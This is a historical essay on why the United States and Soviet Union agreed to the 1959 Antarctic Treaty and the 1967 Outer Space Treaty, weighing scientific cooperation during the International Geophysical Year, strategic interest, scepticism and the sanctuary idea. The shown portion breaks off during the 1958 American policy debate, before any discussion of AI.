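# How Cold War rivals agreed on rules for Antarctica and outer space, and what that shows for AI

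## The two treaties and four explanations of why the rivals agreed

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 set the rules for two regions that lie outside the ordinary system of national territory. The United States and the Soviet Union joined both while they were building nuclear arsenals against each other, and they negotiated the second during the Vietnam War. Both treaties are still in force. Political scientists use the word regime for the treaties, rules, meetings and habits by which states govern one area of activity, and each treaty became the foundation of one. The two treaties now come up in debates about whether rival powers could agree on limits for artificial intelligence. How useful the comparison is depends on why the rivals agreed, which scholars dispute.

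The main events came within ten years:

- July 1957 to December 1958: Scientific unions run the International Geophysical Year (IGY), a programme of coordinated Earth and space observation which, despite its name, lasts eighteen months.
- 4 October 1957: The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, during the IGY.
- 1958: The United States invites the eleven other countries with IGY programmes in Antarctica to negotiate a treaty for the continent.
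- 1 December 1959: The twelve sign the Antarctic Treaty, which enters into force in June 1961.
- 5 August 1963: The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space.
- October and December 1963: The United Nations General Assembly adopts two resolutions, one against stationing nuclear weapons in space and one setting out legal principles for its use. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* describes them as the basis of the later treaty.
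- 27 January 1967: The Outer Space Treaty opens for signature in Washington, London and Moscow. It enters into force on 10 October.

### What the treaties do

The Antarctic Treaty reserves the area south of 60 degrees south for peaceful purposes. It bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste there, and guarantees freedom of scientific research. Seven of the twelve original signatories, known as the claimant states, claim territory on the continent: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Under what is known as the claims freeze, the treaty leaves their claims neither recognised nor renounced and bars new ones. Popular accounts often get this wrong. Guido, in *How the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 Influenced the Outer Space Treaty*, wrongly writes that the parties decided no country could claim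 any part of Antarctica. The consultative parties, the states with a vote in treaty meetings, make the decisions. They are the original twelve and others that have since done substantial research on the continent. Each may send observers to inspect any station.

The historian Stephen Buono, in *The Province of All Mankind* (2025), regards the Outer Space Treaty's seventeen articles as the backbone of international space law. Under its non-appropriation rule, no state may acquire any part of outer space, the Moon or another celestial body by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means" (quoted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outer Space Treaty*). Every state may explore and use space freely, but must do so for the benefit of all countries. States are liable for damage that their spacecraft cause and must help astronauts in distress. By June 2024,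 115 states had joined, according to the Arms Control Association. Any of them can leave with a year's notice.

The US State Department's summary of the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* divides the weapons article into two parts. The first bans states from putting nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on a celestial body or anywhere else in space. The second bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests of any kind on the Moon and other celestial bodies. This second part closely follows the Antarctic Treaty, but it does not apply to orbit, where nearly all military activity in space takes place.

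The treaties differ mainly in how much military activity they ban. The Antarctic Treaty demilitarizes Antarctica, which means it bans all military activity there, whereas denuclearization would ban only nuclear weapons. The Outer Space Treaty bans only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from orbit, so a state may lawfully operate a spy satellite or station a conventional weapon there. The treaty also doesn't prohibit a state from firing a nuclear missile through space at a target on Earth.

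| | Antarctica | Moon and other celestial bodies | Earth orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial claims | Old claims frozen, new ones barred | Barred | Barred |
| Military bases and manoeuvres | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Conventional weapons | Banned | Testing banned | No ban |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Banned | Banned | Banned, except for missiles passing through |
| On-site inspection | Any station, at any time | Visits with notice, on a basis of reciprocity | None |

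Both treaties are also narrow, which was a point of dispute for several years. In 1959 the Soviet lawyer Evgeny Korovin argued for issue linkage, which means making agreement on one matter depend on concessions in another. *In Search of Global Security* (McKenna, 2021) quotes him as writing that "the disarmament of outer space cannot be divorced from disarmament on Earth". A government that took this position could not sign any agreement on space until it had settled much larger questions about missiles and bases. Moscow later dropped the demand, and any explanation of the Outer Space Treaty has to account for that change.

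### Scientists made agreement possible

When the twelve governments met in Washington in 1959, their scientists had already spent eighteen months sharing Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year (IGY). *International Cooperation during the Space Race* (Cross, 2022) recounts that the IGY grew from 26 participating countries to 67, with about 60,000 scientists. Its core rule was that data should be freely available to everyone, and three World Data Centers collected the results. Soviet and American researchers followed a common plan at a time when their governments could agree on very little.

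People who credit the scientists hold that this experience made the treaty much easier to negotiate. Rival countries had already run stations on the same continent, which showed that they could coexist there. The research left questions open, which gave governments a reason to stay and keep sharing results. The scientific unions had also set up a permanent committee in 1958 to coordinate Antarctic research. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Scientists and politicians fall into step* says the success of the IGY "was not lost on the politicians and diplomats" and presents the treaty as following from it.

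The argument for space is similar, though the link to the eventual treaty is less direct. Cross points out that Sputnik was launched as part of an international programme that had made satellites a shared goal, and that scientists and space officials later arranged exchanges and joint satellite projects between the two countries. In McKenna's summary, the political theorist Daniel Deudney holds that joint projects, with the IGY as a leading example, can defuse conflicts and guard against a breakdown in relations between states.

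### Each superpower gained from the agreement

A second explanation is that rivals can agree out of self-interest, without goodwill. They often face what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which each side arms for its own safety but makes the other less safe, so both spend more and neither gains. A ban that both sides keep lets them escape this, because each gives up a possible advantage but no longer has to fear that the other will gain it first.

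Deudney, who also values cooperation for its own sake, attributes the non-appropriation rule to uncertainty. Neither government knew in 1967 who would reach the Moon first, and both preferred to waive any claim rather than risk coming second. This reasoning can apply even to a state that thinks it will probably win, if it would lose more from a rival's claim than it would gain from its own. An article in The Space Review, an online magazine, applies it to President Lyndon Johnson. His intelligence services were telling him that the Soviet Union was on course for the Moon, and he had a war in Vietnam to pay for. He might lose the race if he cut the space budget, so he proposed that neither country put nuclear weapons in space or own the Moon, whoever landed first.

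The United States had other things to gain. Buono notes that if orbit stayed peaceful, the United States could safely photograph the Soviet Union from there. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted a quick agreement to show that the superpowers could cooperate "even in the face of the Vietnam conflict". General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate that arms control belonged within military policy and was not an alternative to it.

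In Antarctica, rivalry among states with claims on the Antarctic Peninsula had shown signs of turning into open conflict in the late 1940s, and some governments feared that the region would become a pawn in the Cold War, according to the Australian Antarctic Program. With a treaty that kept every army out, neither superpower had to watch a remote continent for the other's bases.

### The treaties banned what neither side wanted

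Sceptics accept that the superpowers acted from self-interest but doubt that they gave anything up. They think weapons in orbit were easy to ban because they were poor weapons. A bomb on a satellite costs more than one on a missile in a silo or a submarine, and it is harder to aim. According to Buono, many scholars agree that the two governments would never have signed if useful space weapons had been feasible.

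Walter McDougall, whose 1985 history of the space age is still the standard work, called the Outer Space Treaty "all show and no substance" as a means of keeping weapons out of space. He granted that it had helped space technology develop in an orderly way and had opened space to developing countries' programmes. But he mocked diplomats for celebrating as if they had prevented a war between astronauts and cosmonauts over the Moon. Newspapers had made the same complaint at the time. The *Chicago Tribune*, for example, saw "nothing to gain" from a military installation on the Moon.

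The sceptics can also point out that two days before the signing ceremony, the Soviet Union carried out its first fully successful test of a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS). This missile entered orbit and left it before completing a circuit, so that it could strike from an unexpected direction. The Johnson administration decided that a weapon which never completed an orbit did not break the treaty. If the ban did not cover the only orbital weapon that either side was then testing, it is hard to say what anyone gave up by agreeing to it.

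Everett Dolman, a political scientist who wants the United States to dominate space by force, is harsher than McDougall. He describes the negotiations as "a perverse competition of who could out-cooperate whom" and sees the treaty as a manoeuvre that gave the United States time and checked Soviet expansion. But McKenna shows that Dolman also explains the treaty by the need to keep territory of military value from an enemy. A state has no reason to keep something worthless from its rival, so on this point Dolman is closer to those who see a strategic bargain than to McDougall.

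### A shared idea of space as a sanctuary held governments back

Buono and Cross think these explanations leave out why the agreement was about space. Theories of interest can explain why two rivals might cooperate on something, but Cross observes that many other subjects would have been easier, since the rockets that launched satellites were closely related to the missiles that carried warheads. Her answer is what she calls the original spaceflight idea, that space should be an arena for peaceful exploration to the benefit of all mankind. The idea took shape in the amateur rocket societies of the 1920s, decades before anyone could reach orbit, and scientists and enthusiasts on both sides of the Cold War held it. Cross claims that it marked out space as a place where leaders who wanted to ease tensions could try to do so, not that it ended the rivalry.

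Buono calls the same body of thought "sanctuary politics". In his account, its supporters believed that spaceflight would bring an era of more harmonious relations between states, but only if governments kept war and imperialism out of space. He traces these beliefs through American policy, from the choice of a civilian space agency in 1958 to the Outer Space Treaty. McKenna, who takes neither side, also counts Eisenhower and Kennedy as supporters of space as a sanctuary.

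Law made the idea binding on governments. After Sputnik, space lawyers disagreed about when to write rules. Some wanted to wait for the facts, arguing that nobody can write a highway code without knowing how cars perform. Others, led by the American lawyer Andrew Haley, wanted to set out what states must not do in space before technology and rivalry settled the matter. Buono thinks the Outer Space Treaty owed most to Haley's side. Its prohibitions accumulated over several years. Guido notes that Eisenhower asked the United Nations in September 1960 to extend the principles of the Antarctic Treaty to space. A General Assembly resolution followed in 1961, then the test ban and two more resolutions in 1963. The American negotiator Arthur Goldberg later recalled that when the superpowers exchanged drafts in 1966, they already agreed on about four fifths of the content. This was largely because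 both had copied from these earlier texts.

Buono treats ideals and interests as compatible. He grants that the sanctuary idea appealed to cold warriors because it improved the American image, protected spy satellites and avoided an arms race that would have made nobody safer. This makes his account more believable but harder to test, since a policy that served both ideals and interests is evidence for either. His subject is American policy, so he explains less about why Moscow agreed. Neither he nor Cross tries to explain the Antarctic Treaty, which appears in their accounts as a precedent or as one of the fields the IGY influenced.

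### Where the explanations can be tested

The four explanations overlap, and a reader could accept parts of several, but they make different predictions about some facts.

One reason to doubt that scientists opened the way is that their cooperation may not have come before the governments' interest in a treaty. The Australian Antarctic Program praises the IGY, but in its account diplomats began to talk seriously about a treaty while the claimants were quarrelling, and scientists "used the opportunity" to win support for their research. A short public history can't settle which came first, but it shows that the sequence is open to question. The sequence is also uncertain for space. Cross dates the Soviet entry into the IGY to 1955, after it had become clear that the programme would include satellites, and both governments already had satellite projects of their own. The Soviet Union may have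 joined for the science or to protect the stake it already had in satellites.

McDougall's position depends on whether either side gave up a weapon or base it wanted. Both countries drew up plans for military installations on the Moon, and the US Air Force spent years on a military space plane. Such a programme counts against McDougall only if it had serious backing and ended more because of the wish to keep weapons out of space than because of cost or technical failure. The strategic account is consistent with either result, because a government may sensibly give up something it wants when its rival does the same.

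A government that signs a treaty for strategic gain would be expected to insist on being able to detect cheating. The Antarctic rules fit that expectation, since inspectors may visit any station. But nobody has the right to inspect anything in orbit, so each side had to rely on its own satellites, radars and other sensors, later called national technical means. Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense, conceded to the Senate that the Soviet Union could orbit a few nuclear weapons without American knowledge, but argued that so few would pose no significant threat. Buono presents this as reassurance to doubtful senators, and it evidently worked, since they approved the treaty by 88 votes to none. Vance's argument is also close to the sceptics' view that the United States could accept weak checks because cheating would have gained the Soviet Union so little.

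States outside the superpower bargain mattered in Antarctica, because seven of the twelve parties had territorial claims to protect and no treaty could work without them. This counts against explaining the Antarctic treaty as a deal between Washington and Moscow. For space, the evidence is mixed. United Nations membership grew from 82 to 123 between 1958 and 1967, and most of the new members were former colonies with reason to fear that powerful states would again divide territory among themselves. Brazil insisted on moving the promise that space activity would benefit all countries, whatever their level of development, from the preamble to the first article, where it would be binding. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* concludes that the United States had to accept this to secure broad agreement. India wanted the ban on weapons in space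 to cover conventional arms as well, but did not get it.

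## The International Geophysical Year and whether scientists led the way

The idea for the IGY came from a dinner in Silver Spring, Maryland, on 5 April 1950. The physicist James Van Allen and his wife Abigail had invited some colleagues to meet Sydney Chapman, a British geophysicist. Scientists had already held two Polar Years, in 1882–83 and 1932–33, when several countries took weather and magnetic readings in the polar regions at the same time. After dinner, Chapman and the American radio engineer Lloyd Berkner proposed a third. They chose 1957–58 because Chapman expected the sun to be at its most active then (Korsmo 2007, *The Genesis of the International Geophysical Year*).

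Berkner had been executive secretary of the board that coordinated research for the US armed services, and its panels had looked into every subject the IGY later covered. He also advised the State Department on psychological warfare and thought international scientific meetings were a good place to learn what Eastern bloc scientists knew.

But he and Chapman took the proposal to the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a non-governmental federation, rather than to governments. ICSU set up a special committee, usually known by its French initials, CSAGI, under Chapman. Its members represented disciplines such as oceanography and seismology, not countries. Each participating country formed a national committee, which raised money and ran the stations.

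The plan soon expanded beyond the poles. In August 1951 the Danish meteorologist Johannes Egedal argued that scientists should take readings all over the Earth, especially at the equator, and he later suggested the new name to Chapman. *Communicating Science in the Sputnik Era* (Walsh, 2001) reports that the first invitations met with little enthusiasm, and that the response improved once the study covered the whole planet.

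The Soviet Union joined the IGY late. It did not belong to ICSU, and no Soviet scientist took part in the early planning. ICSU sent the Soviet Academy of Sciences an invitation in September 1952, and three more letters followed in 1953. Working from Soviet archives, Bulkeley (2008), in *Aspects of the Soviet IGY*, found that one department of the Academy answered warmly while another held the letter for months without acting on it. Most senior figures avoided taking a position until after Stalin's death in March 1953. The Academy accepted in March 1954, a month before the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told UNESCO that the Soviet Union was about to join the organization.

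The letters that Bulkeley found date Moscow's decision to join to seven months before CSAGI added satellites to the programme. Cross's later date had allowed the suspicion that Moscow joined because of satellites. A general opening to international bodies after Stalin fits the dates better. If that explanation is right, political change in Moscow came first, and the scientists made use of it.

Once in, the Soviet Union ran 223 stations, second to the 558 of the United States, out of a world total of 2,456.

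### Shared data and its limits

The United States and the Soviet Union each hosted one of the three World Data Centers, and Europe and Japan shared the third. Keeping copies in several places protected the data in case any one centre was destroyed. Korsmo writes that any researcher who could get to a data centre had a right to enter. The Soviet delegate Vladimir Belousov helped secure this right at a CSAGI assembly in 1955 by insisting that the data go to all scientists.

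Practice fell short of this on both sides. In March 1958 a Soviet working group on oceanography worried that foreigners would get observations made for the country's own Five-Year Plan, so it decided to store these at the Moscow centre but handle them separately from the IGY data. A survey for the US committee in 1959 found that the flow of Soviet data was above the world average in several disciplines, but weak on auroras and glaciers and unsatisfactory on rockets and satellites. The Moscow centre's own 1960 list of everything it had sent and received included nothing on rockets or satellites. Western committees did not always share fully either. Sending data to Moscow as well as to the Western centres was optional, and in many categories fewer than half of the national committees did it.

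Scientists exchanged the most, then, where their governments had the least to hide.

### Antarctica without politics

In October 1954, at a CSAGI assembly in Rome, Soviet delegates said they hoped to send an expedition to Antarctica. CSAGI had asked for as many countries as possible to send one. But the Eisenhower administration had long wanted to keep the Soviet Union off the continent. Its Operations Coordinating Board, a Cold War policy body, set up a working group to see whether this was still possible.

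Berkner, now in charge of CSAGI's Antarctic planning, tried to help. Bulkeley reconstructs his scheme from the letters. A meeting in Paris would share out the remaining sites among the eight countries that had already announced expeditions, before the Soviet Academy could formally announce its own. Another scientific union would host the meeting, because CSAGI would have had to notify every national committee. But the French organiser, Georges Laclavère, was away in Assam and received the full proposal weeks late. By then the Soviet Academy had joined his union, and he had to consider his future dealings with it. He sent Belousov all the papers. The Academy announced an expedition a week before the meeting opened, and Belousov arrived on the third day, after trouble with his visa. He asked for the South Pole, where the Americans had already announced a station, and accepted sites elsewhere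 in the interior. After that, nobody could realistically keep the Soviet Union out.

This July 1955 meeting also produced the working agreement that later accounts of the treaty celebrate. The meeting's president opened by saying that it was purely scientific and not concerned with politics. The Chilean ambassador proposed a resolution to that effect, and the delegates passed it unanimously. Governments then set aside their sovereignty disputes while the research lasted. In practice, a country could build a station on land that another country claimed, and neither would treat the station as evidence of who owned the land.

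In *Politics at the first Comité Special de l'Année Geophysique Internationale (CSAGI) Antarctic conference*, Bulkeley (2009) regards the Chilean resolution as itself a political move. Chile had a territorial claim to protect, and a rule that stations had no political significance also kept foreign stations from weakening that claim. Delegates reported that political interventions kept disturbing the meeting. In January 1956, a New Zealand newspaper carried a report that all the countries sending parties were expected to make territorial claims (The Press, 1956). The leader of the Australian expedition had hoped to reach the Soviet landing site first, so that he could "welcome" the Russians to Australia's sector.

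The arrangement still held. In February 1956, the Soviet expedition raised its flag over Mirny, on the coast of the territory Australia claimed. In December 1957, it set up Vostok, near the South Geomagnetic Pole, using supplies that tractor trains had hauled more than 1,400 kilometres inland. A year later, another party reached the Pole of Inaccessibility, the most remote point on the continent, and kept a temporary station there for twelve days.

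Twelve countries took part in the IGY's Antarctic programme: the seven claimant states, the United States, the Soviet Union, Belgium, Japan and South Africa. Time reported in *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* that Eisenhower's treaty invitation of May 1958 went only to these countries, so a government needed an IGY project there to be invited. Moscow had asserted since 1950 that it had a right to join any talks about Antarctica, and the IGY gave it stations on the ice to back this up. If Berkner's plan had worked, Washington could have left the Soviet Union out more easily, but it would have had more difficulty getting a meaningful treaty.

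### Satellites and the right to fly over other countries

Berkner was also behind the proposal to launch satellites during the IGY, which CSAGI adopted in Rome on 4 October 1954. The Soviet delegates had missed the working session on the proposal. Their accreditation had come late, and in the meantime they had gone to look at volcanoes in southern Italy. They returned for the last day with no instructions about satellites.

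The idea suited Eisenhower for reasons that had little to do with geophysics. He feared a surprise nuclear attack and wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from above, but no law settled whether a satellite could cross another country without permission. In February 1955 a secret panel on surprise attack recommended launching a small scientific satellite to establish what it called "freedom of space" for the military satellites that would follow. Hall (1992), in *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, adds that Eisenhower's advisers wanted space to be legally open to all, like the high seas. The IGY was ideal for this purpose because few governments would object to a civilian satellite in a worldwide research programme. Lai describes this as the administration's hope when it invested in the programme. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *What Eisenhower Did Not Reveal*, even the leading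 civilian planners of the American IGY did not know of the aim.

The White House announced an IGY satellite on 29 July 1955, and within days the Soviet Union said it would launch one too. The Soviets then disclosed very little about their plans. At a CSAGI session in Brussels that September, the Soviet representative, N. Pinus, said nothing during the discussion of rockets and satellites. Korsmo quotes an American who assumed Pinus spoke no English until he answered a remark at an embassy reception in perfect English and walked off.

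Secrecy was only part of the reason. Bulkeley shows that the Soviet IGY committee had little to tell, because rocket engineers ran the satellite project separately. Their chief, Sergei Korolyov, offered his government a launch just before the IGY, to beat the Americans. Nikita Khrushchev approved the satellite only after he was assured that it would not delay the missile that was to carry it. The Soviet committee did not name a convener for its own working group on rockets and satellites until three months after Sputnik's launch.

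The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, as an IGY conference on rockets and satellites was ending in Washington. The satellite transmitted on frequencies that Western tracking stations had not prepared for. The Soviet committee had sent the frequencies to Washington six weeks earlier, but for unknown reasons the letter never reached the American panel that needed it.

The satellite passed over many countries, and no government protested. According to NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone*, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, remarked four days after the launch, after talking to Eisenhower, that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally". The Soviet Union had set the precedent the United States wanted, so it could hardly object when American satellites passed over Soviet territory.

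It is hard to say how much of this silence the IGY explains. It had given other governments two years' notice that satellites were coming, and it gave Sputnik a scientific label, although NASA notes in *65 Years Ago* that the satellite carried no scientific instruments. But the American government, which had the strongest reason to protest, had been hoping for exactly this precedent. The IGY provided the occasion to set it, but the people who sought it wanted to take photographs from satellites.

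### Nuclear tests under a scientific cover

The same programme was also used as cover for weapons tests. After Sputnik, Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, suggested that a nuclear explosion high above the Earth would fill part of the planet's magnetic field with trapped electrons. A dense enough shell of them might disable missiles passing through. Eisenhower approved the experiment, Project Argus, in March 1958. It had to be done quickly because by August the United States had announced that it would stop nuclear testing at the end of October.

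Buono's *The Province of All Mankind* describes how a naval force of nine ships and more than 4,000 men then exploded three nuclear weapons in space, on 27 and 30 August and 6 September 1958, in the middle of the IGY. Van Allen's team at the University of Iowa built the instruments for Explorer 4, the satellite that measured the radiation, but only a few of its members knew what the satellite was for. The Pentagon's new research agency prepared cover stories that tied most of the work to the IGY. Because Explorer 4 was officially an IGY satellite, its findings had to be public, but the Pentagon classified the Argus results and released only the rest of the data.

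The secret lasted about six months. In March 1959 two Soviet scientists wrote in the newspaper *Izvestiya* that some particles near the Earth might have an artificial origin, and *The New York Times* published the story on 19 March. Far larger explosions followed, including the American Starfish Prime test of 1962.

Argus makes it difficult to separate the scientists from the governments, since Van Allen, who had hosted the 1950 dinner, was now working on a secret weapons experiment. He later spoke of a "haze of ambiguity" over whether his work was classified. Walsh found in Van Allen's papers a New Year card from a Soviet colleague and a list of ten questions about Soviet research. A visitor whom Van Allen took to be from the CIA had left him the list after he attended a conference in Moscow. Argus does not prove that the IGY was a front, however, as most of the 67 countries had no connection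 with Argus and most participants knew nothing about it.

### What the scientists can take credit for

The strongest statement that scientists led the International Geophysical Year (IGY) came from a scientist, Odishaw (1958), who was executive director of the US committee. In *The Meaning of the International Geophysical Year*, a speech from December 1958, he called the IGY "an enterprise of private persons" and argued that it had worked because its members, unlike diplomats, did not have to worry about national face. Scientists had decided what to measure and then asked for support. But he also told his audience that Congress had provided $43.5 million and that the Defense Department had supplied extensive logistics for the polar, rocket and satellite work. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the IGY lists the National Academy of Sciences and the Operations Coordinating Board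 as the two main channels for the government's interest. The Board had tried to keep the Soviet Union out of Antarctica. In Moscow, the organisers took their major problems straight to the Communist Party's Central Committee.

Government funding does not by itself disprove that scientists led the way, since no private body could have paid for polar expeditions. A better test is what continued after the programme ended, and here the scientists have a good case. The permanent committee for Antarctic research planned for work beyond the IGY. A similar committee for space research followed in October 1958, with an American and a Soviet vice-president. In its first resolution on cooperation in space, adopted that December, the United Nations General Assembly cited the IGY's success and asked a new temporary committee to consider continuing the IGY's space research permanently. That committee became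 the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS).

The geographer Klaus Dodds, however, rejects the idea that the IGY was a "magic bullet" in Dodds (2010), *Guest editorial—the 1959 Antarctic Treaty*. He thinks the claimant states tolerated foreign stations partly because they had agreed to do so for only eighteen months. He also points out that science had made the Antarctic dispute worse before it helped to calm it. Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom had spent years surveying the same peninsula, each hoping to show that it had the best maps and therefore the best claim. In 1958 the British government even discussed leaving Antarctica, and Dodds thinks the treaty saved British research there, which reverses the usual story that science made the treaty possible.

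His point about time seems right, but the shortness of the truce also meant that the IGY pushed governments towards a treaty, even where it had not made them trust each other. A dozen countries would still have expensive stations on the ice when the truce ran out, and American officials already feared that the Soviet stations would stay.

The IGY's influence is clearest in the Antarctic Treaty's provisions on science. In Article II, the parties agreed that freedom of research would continue "as applied during the International Geophysical Year", and in Article III they agreed to exchange plans, staff and results. The IGY also determined which states founded the treaty. States tried out the freeze on territorial claims during the IGY, though Dodds notes that Chile had separately advocated suspending claims, so scientists cannot take all the credit for it. The IGY's rules concerned measurements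 and data, and included nothing like the treaty's bans on military bases and nuclear explosions or its right to inspect any station.

The IGY explains less about the rules for space. It helped establish that satellites may pass over any country, which the Outer Space Treaty later protected as a freedom to explore and use space. It cannot explain the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, since the United States exploded three nuclear weapons in space while the IGY was under way. It also does not explain the non-appropriation rule, because the IGY's truce over territory applied to a continent where people had already built stations, while in 1958 nobody had yet landed even a probe on the Moon.

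## Why the United States called an Antarctic conference in 1958

The truce that scientists had arranged in 1955 would expire with the IGY on 31 December 1958, and the United States had no settled plan for what should follow. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) dates the first official American statement on the continent to 1924, when Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes held that discovering unknown land gave a country no valid claim unless people then settled there. This position grew into a policy of recognising nobody's claims, making none, and reserving all American rights, which kept American options open but left the question of claims unresolved.

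The declassified papers show in unusual detail how the Eisenhower administration replaced that policy. *The Return of Antarctica and the Origins and Future of Potential Conflict* (2014) suggests that officials spoke plainly in these meetings because the subject did not seem urgent.

### The failed plans of 1948

Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom all claimed the Antarctic Peninsula, the warmest part of the continent and the easiest to reach. *National Interests and Claims in the Antarctic* lists their names for it as Graham Land (British), Tierra San Martín (Argentine) and Tierra O'Higgins (Chilean), while Americans called it the Palmer Peninsula. Britain asked the other two to take the dispute to the International Court, but they refused, and in 1948 Britain sent two warships.

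The quarrel worried Washington, which had friends on both sides. According to *History of United States Policy in Antarctica* (Reynolds, 1963), a lecture by a State Department official, the Americans suggested to Britain in January 1948 an arrangement between the claimant states and the United States. The British wanted to settle the claims first and to leave out Deception Island, off the peninsula. They were also unsure how to treat signs of Soviet interest.

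The United States then drafted a plan for a trusteeship, in which a group of states would govern Antarctica under the United Nations. It would make its own claim and merge it with the seven existing claims. The British preferred a condominium, in which the eight states would hold sovereignty jointly, so the United States proposed that to all the claimant states on 9 August 1948. Most were unenthusiastic because each would have had to share land it considered its own with seven other states. The proposal also prompted Belgium and South Africa to ask to join any future talks.

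Chile proposed instead that governments set aside the question of claims for five to ten years and let each other travel and do research throughout the continent. The United States would first make a claim, so that it had the same standing as the others. American officials revised this "standstill" proposal many times up to 1955, but never got the claimants to agree on a text. It was closer to the 1959 claims freeze than the other plans were, but it was still an agreement among only eight countries. Anyone else who wanted to do research, including the Soviet Union, would have had to apply to a commission.

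### The Soviet memorandum of 1950

The Soviet government had followed these talks through official statements and the press. On 7 June 1950 it sent a memorandum to the United States and every claimant state except Chile. *The Soviet Memorandum on the Antarctic, 1950* (1950), the published translation, argued that the Russian navigators Bellingshausen and Lazarev had been the first to reach Antarctic shores. It also said that nine tenths of the world's whale catch came from Antarctic waters, where Soviet fleets also hunted, and that weather observations there mattered to the northern hemisphere. It concluded that all interested countries should take part in the negotiations, and that the Soviet government could not "recognize as legal any decision" taken without it.

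The memorandum claimed no territory. Moscow asked to be included and offered to examine any proposal from other governments. Kirwan (1950), in *Russia and Antarctica*, called the memorandum a curious development in the Cold War, though not entirely a surprise. The year before, Soviet geographers had appealed to their government to stop other countries from discussing an eight-nation trusteeship without the Soviet Union.

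The note had little immediate effect. The Press reported from Washington that the United States did not intend to make a new proposal. When the idea of using the International Court to stop Soviet activity in Antarctica came up, a State Department official doubted that Moscow would accept the court's authority. Soviet whalers had worked in the region since 1946, but until the IGY the Soviet Union had no station on the continent and could be ignored.

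### What the allies wanted

All the Soviet stations were in the sector that Australia claimed. After the Soviet Union announced its plans for an expedition, Australia hurriedly invited the expedition to appear to be its host, but the Soviet Union ignored the invitation. Richard Casey, Australia's minister for external affairs, had warned American and New Zealand ministers as early as September 1955 about Soviet plans for regular flights to Antarctica.

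The Australians at first hoped that the Soviet scientists would leave when the IGY ended. In February 1957 the American IGY committee wanted to extend the Antarctic programme by a year, and there was also a proposal for an international commission to coordinate research afterwards. In a secret cablegram, which the National Archives of Australia has published, the department instructed Australian diplomats to oppose both. It reasoned that the longer the Russians stayed "in our territory", the more they would be tempted to remain, and that it would be hard to keep them off a commission. When Secretary of State John Foster Dulles visited in March 1957, Casey asked him to do something about the political situation that would follow the IGY.

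Britain's claim in Antarctica conflicted with those of Argentina and Chile. In 1952 Argentines fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing on the peninsula and forced it back to its ship. Early the next year the British tore down Argentine and Chilean huts on Deception Island. Defending the claim cost Britain money every season, so it would have welcomed a settlement that protected the claim without further expeditions. A settlement would have helped the United States too. *Cold Calculations*, a history of the treaty's nuclear provisions, notes the American fear that voting against the Argentine and Chilean claims would turn the Latin American countries against the United States at the United Nations.

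New Zealand was the only claimant state prepared to surrender its claim, according to Te Ara's *Antarctica and New Zealand*, and in January 1958 it advised Washington that a conference could succeed only if the Soviet Union was invited.

### The case for an American claim

American policy was still moving towards a territorial claim when Casey made his appeal. The obvious area to claim was the sector between roughly 90 and 150 degrees west, which no country had claimed. American expeditions had also explored much of the land that other countries claimed.

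Eisenhower doubted the value of such a claim. In January 1956, he said that even if Antarctica had minerals, the cost of extracting them would make their value highly problematic, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956). Dulles foresaw many difficulties in making a claim.

The Council nevertheless approved a claim in principle on 26 June 1957. The United States would wait until the IGY was no longer a major consideration and then announce its full and final claim, which would cover a large part of the continent. But the minutes, in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), show that members were reluctant to pay to support it. The defense secretary, Charles Wilson, complained about the expense, and the budget director thought it was a very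 bad time to claim territory. The Council was also planning to keep fewer people in Antarctica, and Eisenhower supposed that the country would probably need no permanent stations there after 1958.

In September 1957 Dulles brought in the diplomat Paul Daniels to develop a policy. Daniels held secret talks with Britain, Australia and New Zealand in October, and met the Joint Chiefs of Staff twice in January 1958. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958), which covers the meeting of 10 January, records the Navy's worry that McMurdo, its main Antarctic base, stood on land New Zealand claimed. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, feared that the United States was "building a house on someone else's lot". He suggested that the United States, Australia and New Zealand might jointly assert sovereignty over everything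 they claimed. Robert Murphy of the State Department worried that Moscow might announce a claim before Washington had decided which areas to claim in reply.

Two weeks later the Chiefs pressed for a broad claim. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958), Daniels objected that a very broad claim would cause quarrels with friendly countries that outweighed its advantages. He added that making it during the IGY would bring politics into the research and might lead the General Assembly to take up the matter, which Washington did not want discussed there. When General Thomas White of the Air Force proposed applying the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of keeping European powers out of the Western Hemisphere, Daniels pointed out that much of Antarctica is in the Eastern Hemisphere.

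### Why Washington stopped trying to exclude Moscow

The two departments disagreed more sharply about whether to include the Soviet Union. Burke objected that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, did not keep its agreements. Daniels replied that the Soviet bases would probably stay whatever anyone signed. He argued that other countries would have a better chance to observe Soviet activity in Antarctica if Moscow joined, and that Moscow would probably redouble its efforts if it was left out.

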